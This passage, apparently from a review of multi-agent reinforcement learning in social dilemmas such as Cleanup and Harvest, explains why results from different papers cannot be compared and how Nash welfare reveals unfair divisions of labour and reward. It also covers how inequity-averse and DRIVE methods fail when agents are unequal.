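In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, and anything less than full sharing lowers the return sharply. In Cleanup, full sharing yields little more than half of the best return. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily which actions are rewarding when they keep more of their own reward. A level of sharing that works well in one game may therefore work poorly in another.

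### Why scores from different papers cannot be lined up

The same game can be much harder in one paper than in another. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues put two agents on maps of 49 and 100 squares, and Kong and colleagues used a map of 64. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also used two agents, but on a map of 500 squares. Mohamed and colleagues put five on 450. An agent that cleans on a small map can reach the apples in a few steps, but on a large map, cleaning keeps it away from the apples for much longer. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues also made the cleaning beam fail half the time.

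Versions of Harvest differ even more. Altmann and colleagues had twelve agents play for 250 steps and let them tag one another out of play, while Mohamed and colleagues had seven agents play for 1,000 steps and let them impose fines of 50. Collective returns from the two versions therefore can't be compared.

The learning algorithm also matters. Demir and colleagues used Deep Q-Networks, Wei and colleagues an actor-critic method, and Mohamed and colleagues PPO. Heemskerk's failure to get PPO to learn Harvest at all suggests that a poor score may reflect the algorithm more than the incentive.

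Tuning also biases the comparison, because authors know their own method best. Altmann and colleagues chose shared training settings in two of their games and reused them in the others. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method for each game, then retrained it with eight new random seeds, which guards against picking a lucky run. Jaques and colleagues reported the best setting they found. The same methods can rank differently under these procedures.

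Measures of cooperation can mislead. The share of coins in an agent's own colour doesn't measure how many coins it collects. In one method that Tang and colleagues tested, the agents ended up punishing every action and collected no coins. Guo and colleagues counted the apples left standing in Harvest as a sign of restraint. Agents trained only to benefit others left about 38, compared with 24 for agents trained on the group's total reward. But they collected much less, about 255 compared with 420, because they left apples for others that nobody ate.

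### How collective return hides who pays

Mohamed and colleagues' most productive agents in Cleanup each valued the others' average reward as well as their own. The five agents collected 1,530 apples, but the lowest earner received no reward. The two lowest earners did 96% of the cleaning, while the highest earner collected a third of the apples and hardly cleaned.

To capture this, Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a kind of average that falls steeply when anyone has very little. For returns $R_i$ of zero or more, it is

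$$W = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln(1 + R_i)\right) - 1$$

Each agent's return is first averaged over many episodes, so agents that take turns at an unpleasant job count as equals. The table compares Nash welfare with the equality measure $E$ for three ways of dividing 1,500 apples among five agents.

| Division | Collective return | Equality $E$ | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 each | 1,500 | 1.0 | 300 |
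| 375 for four agents, none for one | 1,500 | 0.8 | 114 |
| 500 for three agents, none for two | 1,500 | 0.6 | 41 |

In the most productive group, two agents did nearly all the work, and the group's Nash welfare was only 70. The inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and their Nash welfare was 270. Ranking the methods by collective return would put the inequity-averse group behind the most productive one.

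Specialization is not necessarily unfair if the cleaner receives peer rewards, as it did with LIO. Collective return doesn't include these rewards, and neither does any measure of equality based only on extrinsic reward. To judge a peer-reward scheme, readers therefore need to know each agent's total reward before and after peer rewards are counted, and whether the rewards an agent gave were deducted from its own.

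When fewer agents clean, the cause may be free riding or division of labour. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests language-model agents in a version of Cleanup, distinguishes the two by the total amount of cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 agents cleaned almost as much in later trials as in earlier ones, and their returns stayed about the same or rose, which fits division of labour. GPT-6-Sol agents cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which fits free riding.

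### When the agents are not alike

Most of these comparisons use identical agents, so a difference in reward is a reasonable sign that one agent is exploiting another. Demir and colleagues instead used a version of Harvest in which five agents received a reward of 1.5 per apple and the other five received 0.5. An agent in the second group therefore earns a third as much as one in the first when both eat the same number of apples.

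With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents faced such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then collected all the remaining apples sustainably, so their sustainability score looked good even though half the group was inactive. Demir and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which penalizes an agent for straying from a target balance between its own reward and the others' average. Both groups fired their tagging beams equally often, but the low-reward agents aimed at the high-reward ones because removing them narrowed the reward gap.

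The same problem appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma where player 2 always gets 5 less than in the standard game. If player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, player 1 gets −3 and player 2 gets −5. An inequity-averse player 1 loses reward for being ahead, even though player 2 is exploiting it.

To fix this, Demir and colleagues measure how well each agent is doing relative to its own lowest and highest results so far. In the example, player 1, who is exploited, scores 0 because −3 is its worst possible result, and player 2, who defects, scores 1 because −5 is its best. They also let the designer give stronger social preferences to agents with more power over the game, and let agents learn how others are doing from those they can see. With these changes, both groups in Harvest stayed active and tagged each other less. In a version of Coin with unequal rewards, both players learned to collect only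 their own coins. But an agent's range covers only what it has experienced, so one that has always been badly off may appear to be doing well.

Altmann and colleagues did not test DRIVE with unequal agents, but the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that DRIVE would have trouble with them. Suppose player 2 keeps defecting on player 1 and, as in the standard example, only the defector sends a request. Player 2 reports −5, and player 1, whose average is −3, replies with $-3 - (-5) = 2$. The exchange raises the defector's reward from −5 to −3 and lowers the cooperator's from −3 to −5, so DRIVE would reward player 2 for defecting.
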